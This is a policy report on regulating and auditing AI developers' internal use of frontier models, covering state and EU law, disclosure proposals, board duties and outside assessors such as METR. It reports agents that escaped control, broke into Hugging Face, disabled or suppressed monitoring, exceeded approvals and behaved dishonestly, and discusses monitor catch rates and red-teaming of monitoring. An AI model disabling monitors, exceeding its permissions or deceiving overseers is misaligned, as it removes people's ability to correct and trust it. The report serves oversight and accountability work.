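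The rules are less clear about what a developer must file for a model it uses only internally. The Code requires a safety framework, which describes the company's procedures in general terms. It also requires a detailed report on each model, including test results, but only when the model goes on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that, for internal models, regulators will mainly see the framework. But if internal use counts as placing a model on the market, the detailed report should be due as well. The Commission could settle this by stating which reading it will enforce.

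The Code's rules on incidents are easier to apply to internal use because they cover a model's whole life, including the period before release. They also list serious cybersecurity breaches, so the Hugging Face break-in would fit more naturally under the Code than under SB 53.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
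| Training threshold | $10^{26}$ operations | $10^{26}$ | $10^{26}$ | $10^{25}$ |
| Filing on internal use | Summary of risk assessments | Same | Same | Safety framework; possibly a model report |
| Usual schedule | Every three months | Every three months | Every three months | When the framework or model changes materially |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
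| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Log of hazardous uses | No | No | No | No |

### Why none of these laws produces a log

In its summary to California, a company might mention work like the library job in general terms. It would not have to disclose that the session took place, who approved it, or that the attack code still exists. It also would not have to report the number of such sessions, even if it ran 5,000 in three months.

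When a developer redacts a document that it publishes under any of the three state laws, it must keep the unredacted version for five years. This requirement preserves the developer's account of its risks but not the evidence behind that account.

A developer could make logging a legal duty for itself by promising it in its published framework, because all three states can penalise a large developer that breaks its own framework. The developer could later drop the promise by changing the framework, as long as it published the new version with a justification within 30 days. Regulators and journalists would then be able to see the change.

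Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, and companies that use such systems must generally keep the logs for at least six months. The logging rule can apply to internal use because the Act covers systems that a company puts into service for itself.

But a system counts as high-risk mainly because of what people use it for, such as hiring staff or running critical infrastructure, and the ability to write attack code does not put it in that category. The category does include some systems that monitor employees, so a tool like the one OpenAI reportedly used to look for leakers might need a log if a company used it on staff in Europe. The library job probably would not need one, though it could do far more damage.

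### Three gaps, tested against the texts

Kwon and Casper studied these rules as they stood in January 2026, before Illinois acted. They found three gaps that could let internal use escape oversight.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require a developer to review its risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. A developer could therefore call months of daily use a trial and put off the review. This weakness affects only that review. The duty to send summaries every three months applies however much the company uses the model. The law's treatment of human-directed cyberattacks looks like a bigger gap.

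Kwon and Casper also point out that California has no register of the companies its law covers. This matters less now that New York and Illinois will have public lists, since the same few companies will appear on them.

The second gap they describe is that the rules require checks at fixed times, while the company keeps changing the model. In their example, a company assesses a model in January, then spends February retraining it every day and connecting it to new tools. By March the model may be able to do far more, but if each change was small, the company may never have had to disclose anything new. The EU rules call for an update when a model's abilities change materially, but under those rules too, the developer judges what is material.

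Events since January support this criticism. Mythos Preview was in unannounced internal use for six weeks, a period short enough to fall entirely between two summaries filed three months apart. OpenAI shifted work away from Astra within a week, also too quickly for quarterly reports to inform the regulator in time. A developer could instead notify the regulator whenever it gives a more capable model to a large part of its staff.

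The third gap is that regulators depend on what companies tell them. Regulators receive summaries without the underlying test results and have no independent way to find out which internal models exist. This is hard to fix. For example, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Kwon and Casper examined, would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and model weights, but officials would first need to know which company to ask.

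This gap remains in California and New York. Illinois will close part of it in 2028, when auditors will be able to examine the evidence, though they will mostly assess each company against a framework the company wrote.

### California's suit against OpenAI

A regulator can get much more information once it suspects wrongdoing. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October and sued it on 16 November. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told his office it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. Not all of these cases were cyberattacks, but SB 53 does not require companies to file this kind of count.

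The suit claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about the safety of its testing and by letting its agents enter other organisations' systems. It also claims that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it endangers a considerable number of people. The state argues that the break-in was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Bonta also accuses the company of missing or ignoring signs that agents had already escaped.

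According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This comes closer to SB 53's definition of a near miss than the break-in does. Whether it qualifies depends on whether the agents used deception and how much they raised the risk of a catastrophe.

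California wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If the court counted each of the roughly 700 attacking agents as one violation, each defendant would owe $1.75 million, so the court orders could matter much more than the penalties.

OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It points to the technical reports it has published and the safeguards it has added since July. The court has not yet ruled on any of the allegations.

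Both claims rest on broad laws that California could have used without SB 53. Those laws let the state act after something has gone wrong, but they don't give it regular information about internal use.

### Proposals to strengthen the law

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a November report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence. AI changes so fast that lawmakers may lock in bad rules if they act early or leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies then check the companies' claims.

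The law clearly includes the trust part of this approach, but its provisions for checking are much weaker. SB 53 has the Office of Emergency Services review incident reports but gives it no power to inspect a company or demand the tests behind a summary. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call the law a first step and want California to build up its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

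California's government went further on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) presents recommendations from a state agency that consulted four outside experts. They would have the state set baseline safety standards instead of leaving that to the companies. Independent organisations would test and verify models during training and development as well as after release. Companies would report more kinds of incidents and maintain tested plans for shutting down their models. The state could limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI and, in an emergency, order a shutdown.

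These recommendations are not law. Independent checks during development would improve oversight of internal use the most, because they would happen while only the developer has the model. California recently passed two laws that could help supply the checkers. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. The governor's announcement does not propose a log of hazardous uses.

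### The case against more state rules

TechNet, a group of technology executives, opposed Illinois's audit requirement, objecting that the law would require private actors to make "highly subjective determinations", according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The concern is fair because there is no settled standard for deciding whether a company's safeguards against a rogue agent are adequate, though an auditor can easily check whether it filed a summary on time. Latham & Watkins also expects few auditors to have both the technical knowledge and the independence that Illinois demands. A log would reduce the need for subjective judgment by giving auditors facts to check, such as whether every helpful-only session had an approval.

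State laws differ little so far, but another objection is that companies will face a different set of rules in every state. Latham & Watkins thinks a company ready for the California and New York laws will need only modest changes for Illinois, apart from the audit. A company could also use the shortest deadline for every state. But more states may pass laws, and each new law would add another copy of the confidential summaries to protect.

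National rules would avoid much of this duplication. They also make sense because biological weapons and attacks on encryption are national security problems, and federal agencies have classified knowledge that state emergency offices in California and Illinois lack. All three state laws allow their agencies to accept equivalent federal rules on incident reporting, but Congress has not passed any. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker gave the lack of federal rules as his reason for acting. The federal government has instead relied on voluntary arrangements, including a review process for new models that President Trump set up in June.

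Lawmakers could also reasonably wait to see what the existing laws achieve before adding to them. California's first public report on incidents is due in 2027, New York's in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. There is a good case for waiting on detailed rules about how companies must build their safeguards, because those could soon be out of date. The case is weaker for requiring a count of hazardous uses, because if the summaries leave that number out, lawmakers won't learn how much hazardous use there is by waiting for more of them.

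## What a report on internal use should contain

California, New York and Illinois require developers to summarise the risks from internal use, but developers largely decide what goes into the summaries. Two proposals from 2026 would give developers more guidance. Charnock and colleagues list questions for developers to answer about their internal models. Maheshwari and colleagues, writing for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, provide a guide to the evidence a developer should send to a regulator.

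### The two proposals

Charnock and colleagues sort their questions into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. The most informative capabilities question is how far internal models exceed public ones in a field such as cyber-offence. On usage, a developer would state whether its agents typically run for seconds, minutes, hours or days without a person steering them, and what share of changes to its training pipeline a human expert reviews. On safety, it would explain whether it has tried to make a model fool its monitors. On governance, it would state which uses it forbids, roughly how many people have access and how senior they are.

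The paper sets four priorities for companies that won't answer everything: the capability gap, the safeguards, human review of training changes, and the behaviour the company monitors for and how it plans to respond. These priorities leave out the number and seniority of people with access, though this would reveal more than the other items about the risk of misuse by staff and leaders.

Maheshwari and colleagues borrow the detective's categories of means, motive and opportunity and apply them to both AI models and people. These are some of their indicators:

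| | Means | Motive | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaving AI | Scores on AI research and hacking tests; ability to hide its reasoning | Behaviour when it seems to be unwatched; cheating in training | Its permissions; share of known bad behaviour that monitors catch |
| Insiders | Extra help with weapons compared with public models; whether the model refuses harmful requests from staff | Vetting; security violations; number of people flagged | Number of people at each level of access, including helpful-only models; whether the company logs all use |

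A developer would use this evidence to build a safety case, a structured argument that its internal use is acceptably safe. The guide warns that arguments from a lack of means will stop being valid soonest, because models keep improving. Arguments from a lack of opportunity are strongest when the developer regularly tests its controls. The guide predicts that the model's motives will matter most in the long run.

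The insider half of the table is harder to fill in convincingly. A company can test a model in thousands of staged situations, but it can't do that with a researcher. Vetting also does little to guard against the executives who run it.

The guide is still the better basis for a confidential filing because it requires results. A company could answer a question about safeguards by saying only that it uses AI monitors, but under the guide it would also have to state how much known bad behaviour they catch and how often they raise false alarms. It would also have to present the strongest arguments against its own conclusion and explain any missing evidence, so that a regulator could tell a deliberate omission from an oversight.

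The guide is too lenient in letting a developer argue that internal use adds little risk compared with AI that is already public. As public models become more dangerous, that argument would justify increasingly dangerous internal use.

Both proposals call for a report after any significant change and at least every three months. Maheshwari and colleagues add a 14-day deadline when a change undermines the safety case. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and the company announced the model on 7 April. If the 14 days had started when staff got the model, a regulator would have had a full report by 10 March, four weeks before the announcement.

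### Adding a count of hazardous uses

Neither proposal includes how often staff used a hazardous capability. The guide comes closest by including the number of people with access to models with reduced safety filters, but a hundred people with access might use such a model twice a year or all day. Charnock and colleagues considered asking for the number of active internal deployments and how long each had run, but gave this a lower priority. Even those figures would describe the models rather than how often staff used them.

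To add a count, a company has to decide what one use is. The library job involved one request, two agents and 312 commands, so a company could honestly report it as one use, two or 312. The clearest report would count approvals and sessions separately and link every agent's work to the approval it came from. As with approvals, a disabled safeguard is a good trigger for counting a session.

With those definitions, software can produce the totals from the log. OpenAI can work out what its median researcher spends on AI each day, so counting sessions with a filter switched off should be feasible too. An outside assessor could recount a sample.

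The regulator's copy should list each of the riskiest uses separately. For every biological job and every test on a live system, it could give the purpose, the model version, the approver's role, and whether any dangerous result still exists.

### Three levels of disclosure

An assessor, a regulator and the public need different amounts of detail about the same facts. One reasonable division is:

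| Subject | Assessor sees | Regulator receives | Public reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous uses | Every log entry, and the contents of a sample | Exact counts, plus a line for each of the riskiest uses | Counts by category |
| People with access to helpful-only models | Names and roles | Number at each level of seniority | A range, such as 100 to 200 |
| Capabilities | Full test results and the model itself | Main results within 14 days | Large jumps, after a short delay |
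| Share of computing used internally | Meter readings | Exact share | Broad trend, a quarter late |
| Monitors | How they work and known ways around them | Coverage and catch rate for each kind of traffic | Coverage by broad type of traffic, and an overall catch rate |
| Staff vetting | Procedures and past cases | A separate confidential annex | That the company does it |
| Dangerous results | The whole register | Number and age, with biological results listed singly | Number and age of unreported software flaws |

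The assessor needs the records themselves because a false filing can be internally consistent. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, it read five passages omitted from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. This access helps an assessor understand a company's argument, but the company's written answers are weaker evidence than its logs. For the summer's cyber incidents, Anthropic agreed to give METR transcripts from outside the incident period and to let employees share confidential information.

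A regulator mainly needs figures that it can compare between companies and over time, and it can get these without holding transcripts that contain attack code. Maheshwari and colleagues would put the material on insider threats in a separate annex because a malicious employee could use the vetting criteria to avoid suspicion.

The insider annex also needs a short list of readers inside the company. Anthropic's April risk update said that technical employees could generally read the text redacted from the public version. That is a good policy for most redactions, since it lets more people object to an unjustified one, but it would open the insider annex to the employees it is about.

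### What competitors and attackers could learn

Delaying publication protects most of the trade secrets. A broad trend in computing use is much less useful to rivals when it is published three months late, and the company can tell the regulator immediately which family a model belongs to and tell the public later.

Developers can safely publish that agents write training code, because everyone already assumes it, but the exact stage where agents save the most time should stay confidential. Counts of hazardous use are much less sensitive, since learning of 420 requests to look for software flaws does not help a rival build a better model.

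Attackers would be most interested in the monitors. They could use an overall catch rate to estimate their odds of evading detection, but not to improve them. A company with an embarrassing rate could give it to the regulator first and publish it after fixing the problem. Specific weaknesses should stay out of the public version. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic withheld the simple ways to disable its monitoring partly to keep them out of search indexes and AI training data, where a future model might find them.

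The names of people with access to helpful-only models would help spies find someone to recruit, but a range for the number of people with access would help them little. The public version should leave out the number of biological results, because a spy who saw it rise from zero to one would know there was something new to steal.

Publishing only totals doesn't protect people's identities when the numbers are very small. If a company refused one biological request all quarter, colleagues might guess who made it. The company could publish "fewer than five" and give the regulator the exact figure. Combining several companies' figures would make individuals even harder to identify. An earlier draft of SB 53 had the attorney general publish a yearly anonymised summary of incident and whistleblower reports, according to the California State Assembly analysis. That approach suits whistleblower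 reports, but combining coverage figures would conceal which companies were careless.

Redaction requires the most trust from readers, because they can't evaluate the missing text. Anthropic says it redacts text that would increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercial secrets without enough public benefit. It also asks reviewers whether the redactions are appropriate. In August it listed ten controls that protect its model weights and redacted its caveats about six of them, without identifying which six. This secrecy is defensible because the information could help a thief. But an assessor who has read the caveats should state publicly whether they change the conclusion. METR made a statement of this kind at the start of its report on four companies' internal agents.

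### What companies already publish

Anthropic publishes the most. Its 186-page August report revealed an internal model, Model 2, that it does not plan to release (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026). Both proposals would have companies disclose this kind of capability gap. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of these reports but changed his mind because this one contained so much that Anthropic did not have to reveal, some of it alarming.

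The report still has large gaps. It does not list offensive cyber among its four main threats or give it a risk rating, even though cyber incidents were the main reason Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic added that its arguments probably still supported "very low". Because Anthropic can change a rating even when it thinks its arguments probably support the old one, the rating is a poor substitute for figures on what staff and agents did.

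GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the risk reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Anthropic had Mythos 5 check the August draft for omissions, misstatements and excessive redaction. The model had access to internal documents, Slack channels and code, and the review took 24 minutes. The model began by pointing out its conflict of interest, according to The Next Web.

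System cards, the documents that companies publish with new models, contain some results from monitoring internal use. hugobowne's *Reckless Agentic Behavior* summarises the results for Mythos Preview, which got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses and was clearly dishonest in fewer than 0.0002%. Readers can't tell how many cases there were without the total number of responses. For example, 0.01% of a billion responses would be 100,000.

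System cards can also mislead readers about internal use because many of the safeguards they describe are for customers. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse more readily when a user may be high-risk. That safeguard has no effect when a researcher uses a version that doesn't refuse.

OpenAI's research updates give detailed figures on how much work its agents do, and the company has also described some failures. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*, reports that before restoring limited access to the long-running model it had paused, OpenAI added tests for the behaviour that its earlier tests had missed. This account explains better than a general policy would how a company responds to worrying behaviour.

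The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt an internal deployment without the executives' agreement. None of these companies appears to publish how many requests for hazardous use it receives, approves or refuses.

### A specimen quarterly summary

Suppose an invented company publishes these figures for one quarter:

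| Purpose | Requests | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding software flaws on isolated machines | 420 | 399 | 21 |
| Testing live systems with the owner's consent | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Biology and chemistry | 40 | 29 | 11 |
| Other safety research with helpful-only models | 320 | 310 | 10 |
| Total | 800 | 750 | 50 |

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Emergency uses | 6, of which staff reviewed 5 by the next working day |
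| Sessions under the approvals | 90,000 |
| Coverage | 99% logged; monitors read 20% |
| Share of staged misuse that monitors caught when they read it | 80% |
| Alerts | 200, of which 15 reached a person and 3 remain open |
| Confirmed misuse by staff | 0 |
| Agents that exceeded their approval | 7 |
| Time to detect those agents | Median 5 hours, longest 19 days |
| Software flaws not yet reported to maintainers | 140, of which 35 are over 90 days old |

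The regulator's copy would have 41 extra lines, one for each approved job involving live systems, biology or chemistry. An official could read those in an afternoon.

The number of requests may fall because staff are doing less hazardous work, because they have stopped asking, or because one broad permission has replaced 50 narrow ones. The setting that switched off Anthropic's biological filters for contractors would have counted as one approval at most, though it covered 133 million exchanges. The summary should therefore also give the number of sessions.

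The company approved 94% of requests. Approvers may be careless, or careful staff may drop bad ideas before filing them. Results from planted requests that should be rejected would help distinguish the two. A low number of emergency uses is also ambiguous, because a team can relabel emergencies as routine work.

**Coverage** figures depend on which traffic the company measures. According to ai.rud.is, one of Anthropic's monitors reads roughly half of the text from its common agent set-ups at some point, but the cyber incidents happened in traffic that the monitor barely sampled. Anthropic acknowledged that its earlier monitoring work had missed evaluations, where it generally checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Even a brief public summary should therefore report coverage of evaluations and everyday coding separately.

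A drop in alerts may mean that agents are behaving better or that someone has made the monitor less sensitive. The company should report any change to the monitor in the same quarter, along with its new catch rate.

**Zero confirmed misuse** is the most reassuring figure in the table, and it means very little here. The monitors read 20% of sessions and catch 80% of the misuse in them, so each misuse session has only a 16% chance of raising an alert. If there were five such sessions, the chance that the monitors missed them all would be

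$$(1 - 0.2 \times 0.8)^5 \approx 42\%$$

Even with 17 misuse sessions, the monitors would have a 5% chance of catching none. If they read every session, the chance of missing all five misuse sessions would fall to about 0.03%. These figures assume that the monitors catch each session independently, that real misuse is as easy to spot as the staged cases, and that nobody wrongly dismisses an alert. The three open alerts also matter, because a company can keep its count at zero by never finishing an investigation.

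The age of unreported flaws is more informative than their number, which will rise when a company searches harder and will include some duplicates. A flaw left unreported for over 90 days needs an explanation, however many others the company has reported.

**Detection time** can be measured only for incidents that someone has found. A letter to Anthropic from members of Congress, published by the Office of Rep. Casar, said that the earliest of the company's first three cyber incidents occurred in April and took about three months to detect. But Anthropic's scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts had missed a separate batch. SecurityWeek reports that the company found this batch in August while gathering material for METR, and that it contained a fourth incident, from January. This raised the longest delay from three months to about seven. When a wider search changes earlier figures, the next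 quarterly summary should correct them and note that the search has widened.

The company also has to measure an incident's length from when the unauthorized access began, rather than from when it learned of the access. In April, contractors at outside vendors used a stolen key to reach Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of learning about it, but they had already had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks.

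## Boards, outside assessors and whistleblowers

The invented company reported in its quarterly summary that its software logged 99% of hazardous use. Suppose the head of security had secretly exempted the chief executive from logging, so the missing 1% includes every session in which he used a helpful-only model. An administrator who maintains the log notices the gap. Who else could find the gap, and could any of them make the chief executive stop?

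### What directors owe, and to whom

A company's directors supervise its chief executive and can dismiss them. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware law sets their directors' duties. The most relevant duty is to try in good faith to set up a system that brings serious problems to the directors' attention. A judge described this duty in a 1996 case about Caremark, a health care company accused of paying doctors to refer patients, and it is now named after that case.

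Delaware's Supreme Court set out a test for this duty in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors breach it if they utterly fail to set up a reporting system, or if they have one and consciously fail to oversee it, for example by ignoring its warnings. A shareholder has to show that the directors acted in bad faith, not just carelessly. The Caremark opinion called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

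Two later suits got further than most. In 2015 contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries killed three people. Shareholders alleged that the company's board had no food safety committee and did not require managers to report food safety problems to it, and in 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let their case proceed. In 2021 a judge did the same for shareholders of Boeing, after two of its 737 MAX planes had crashed and killed 346 people. They alleged that the board had no regular way of monitoring aircraft safety. The Boeing case settled for $237.5 million.

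If an AI developer's board had never asked about hazardous internal use, it would be in much the same position as Blue Bell's board. But courts treat ordinary business risks more leniently than broken laws. Hackers had used SolarWinds' software to get into its customers' systems, and in 2022 a judge dismissed a suit against the company's directors. The directors had not knowingly let the company break the law, and poor protection against criminals did not by itself show that they had acted in bad faith.

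State AI laws may make directors more careful. SB 53 penalises a large developer that breaks its own safety framework. If a developer has committed in its framework to logging every helpful-only session, directors who know that the chief executive's sessions are exempt and do nothing are knowingly letting the company break the law.

Directors owe this duty to the company and its shareholders. If a model breaks into a hospital's network, the hospital can't sue the directors under Caremark. A shareholder has to sue on the company's behalf, usually after convincing a judge that the board can't decide impartially whether to sue, and any damages go to the company. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh the public interest alongside profit, but only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how they weigh it.

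Officers have a similar duty within their own areas, as a judge held in a 2023 case about McDonald's. That duty could apply to a head of security who hid the exemption from the board, but it wouldn't help the board find out about the exemption.

### Internal audit and the safety committees

Internal auditors are employees who check whether a company's controls work. They normally report to a committee of the board, which also has a say in hiring and dismissing their head, so that managers can't easily punish them for reporting bad news. To check the log, they could compare the list of exemptions with those the board approved and look for accounts with no entries. They would probably find the chief executive's exemption this way. But few internal auditors know how AI agents work, and the chief executive still influences their budget and careers.

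OpenAI has a staff committee called the Safety Advisory Group. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported in 2025 that OpenAI had put all its safety governance under this group, whose leaders serve one-year terms. Rotation brings in new perspectives, but a leader who will soon return to an ordinary job has reason not to upset management. The group also only makes recommendations. Under the framework OpenAI published in April 2025, the chief executive or someone he names makes the final decision, which the board can reverse.

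The Safety and Security Committee has more power. Its members sit on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee could require safety measures, up to halting a model's release. The company's directors must also put its mission ahead of shareholders' profits on questions of safety and security, which is well beyond what Caremark requires.

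Halting a release doesn't restrict a model that the company uses only internally. The committee's power to require other measures seems broad enough to cover internal use, but unless the committee has its own access to the log, it can't act on a problem that management hides.

Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no shares in the company and can elect a majority of its directors. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change this arrangement without the trustees' consent. The trust could replace directors who tolerated a chief executive's exemption from logging, but that would take time, and logging would stay off until the new directors acted.

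### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (through its AI business xAI) signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) sets out the accord's four layers.

The first layer is internal controls. Companies are to monitor their models in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to stop them from hacking or getting into systems unintentionally. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that problems get fixed. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks the controls. An independent board committee receives reports from both and oversees the fixes.

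The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House met the companies. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for the controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for the controls, and they "will aim to" have the board committee meet.

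This order means an auditor could start a month before there are standards to audit against. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditor also has no deadline for finishing. The government won't appoint the auditors or prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies will meet regularly to write standards themselves. Crowell & Moring warn that these meetings could raise antitrust concerns.

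The accord is voluntary and has no penalty, an approach Trump described as "self-policing". The text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), says "it may make sense to codify these steps" later. For now, a company that misses a deadline mainly risks embarrassment, unless it has also written the commitment into a framework that state law enforces. A state could also argue that a broken public promise misled people, as California argues about OpenAI's statements on testing.

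The accord could still matter through company law. Once an independent committee receives an auditor's report, its members can't claim ignorance, and ignoring the report would bring them much closer to breaching their oversight duty under Caremark.

Its biggest gap is that the controls cover what models do but not what staff do with them. A company could satisfy all four layers without anyone asking who used a helpful-only model last month. The controls would flag the chief executive's sessions only if the model did something unexpected in one of them.

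### METR's pilot at four companies

Outside assessors had begun this work before the accord. In a pilot that ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR reviewed internal agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and found that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments. METR tested the companies' models and also drew on non-public information about how the companies used and monitored AI internally, much of it from a detailed questionnaire that METR wrote.

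The pilot assessed companies instead of models, so its timing didn't depend on a release. This suits oversight of internal use, because a company may never release some of the models its staff rely on. The four companies had no right to approve the public report. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response. Under earlier arrangements, METR had needed companies' approval to publish certain evaluations.

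METR acknowledges that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Companies could withdraw without public notice, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left. Companies also removed several details that supported METR's main claims, and the report does not mark where they were removed.

To keep good relations with the companies, METR pushed back on relatively few redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. The lack of comparisons probably hurt the public more than the unchallenged redactions did. A board, a regulator or a job applicant would want to know which of the four companies had the weakest controls, and that company had little to fear from a report that didn't single it out.

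### Assessors inside the company

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper by researchers at GovAI and other institutions, proposes that assessors work in a developer's offices with roughly the same access as its own risk staff. They could then test the real systems, which change too often for the company to keep an accurate copy for outsiders.

Outside assessors would examine at least three things. They would check whether the monitoring of internal agents covers the sessions that matter, recognises misconduct that an agent tries to hide, and alerts someone in time. They would review the agents' permissions, including whether an agent can leave its isolated environment or obtain passwords and computing power that its task doesn't need. They would also check whether the models pursue the goals their developers intended. This would involve testing versions saved during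 training, because a tendency to deceive can appear midway and leave no visible trace in the finished model.

Under the proposal, assessors combine documents, interviews and direct tests. For example, a policy may require staff to review serious alerts within 30 minutes, while the alert queue shows that some waited all weekend. An engineer who was on call can then explain the delay.

Assessors can also red-team the monitoring by playing the part of a misbehaving agent and seeing whether anyone notices. A good exercise tests the human response as well as the software. The assessors should repeat the test after the company makes fixes, because a fix can fail or create a new weakness.

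Assessors would stay permanently and publish a detailed report at least every three months. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already stations at least two inspectors at each nuclear plant, and federal bank examiners have a permanent presence at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. Under the proposal, regular visits would suffice where permanent assessment isn't feasible yet, with extra visits after serious incidents. Unannounced visits would make it harder for a developer to tidy up beforehand, but the developer needs time to vet visitors and set up their access.

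The developer could correct factual errors and redact sensitive information, but could not remove a finding just because it is unflattering. If the developer didn't deal with a serious problem, the assessors would take it to a senior safety employee, then to the board, and in the worst cases to the government. The proposal leaves reporting to the government for later because companies may refuse to let assessors in if it applies now.

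As with approvals and flagged sessions, a complaint about a chief executive should go straight to the board.

### Security and independence

An assessor with this much access may learn how a company trains its models, sometimes just by overhearing a conversation. That knowledge would be valuable to a rival. The proposal is to vet assessors, give them company computers, log what they open, limit what they can take away and make them wait before joining a competitor. Certain senior US bank examiners must similarly wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised.

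These precautions are sensible, but an AI company already accepts a similar risk with its own engineers, who learn more than an assessor does and many of whom could move straight to a competitor. Working on site is also safer in one respect than working remotely, because the company doesn't have to open its sensitive systems to outside connections.

Companies also worry that, in a lawsuit, a court may order them to hand over whatever an assessor writes. A court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a breach of its systems. The proposal recommends agreeing in advance on how to handle such orders. That seems right, although fear that evidence of wrongdoing might reach a court is a poor reason to keep assessors out.

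Independence is the harder problem. People who share an office for a year become friends, and an assessor who hopes for another contract may soften a finding. The proposal would rotate assessors, have colleagues outside the company review their work, and ban payments that depend on the result. Each measure has a drawback. For example, a new assessor may need months to learn the systems, and few people have the skills for the job.

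Outside assessments can also be expensive. In METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, the AI analysis alone cost about $400,000 at the prices customers pay. An evaluator that relies on free computing from the company it assesses has a reason not to displease that company. Developers that choose their own assessors can also avoid those who ask difficult questions. A state could instead assign assessors from a register, such as the one California is setting up for AI auditors, and pay them from a fee on all large developers.

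The proposal's three areas also mostly concern what AI agents do, so it has the same gap as the accord. Assessors should also check approvals, exemptions and people's use of helpful-only models. They could run a harmless test session from each of a sample of accounts, including the chief executive's, and check whether each session appears in the log.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to

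OpenAI hosted a trial of this approach from 21 July to 11 August. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes testing by one person from METR and one from Redwood Research. The testers could read OpenAI's code and monitor settings, and they interviewed about a dozen technical staff. They found several new weaknesses.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the testers could not independently disclose those redactions. METR saw more of the monitoring system than in its spring pilot but could tell the public less about it. OpenAI says it has fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but the testers have not verified this.

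Anthropic's terms are better. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 15 October 2026) announced that METR staff had started to receive employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* adds that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted text. METR still has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

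Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both companies were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open.

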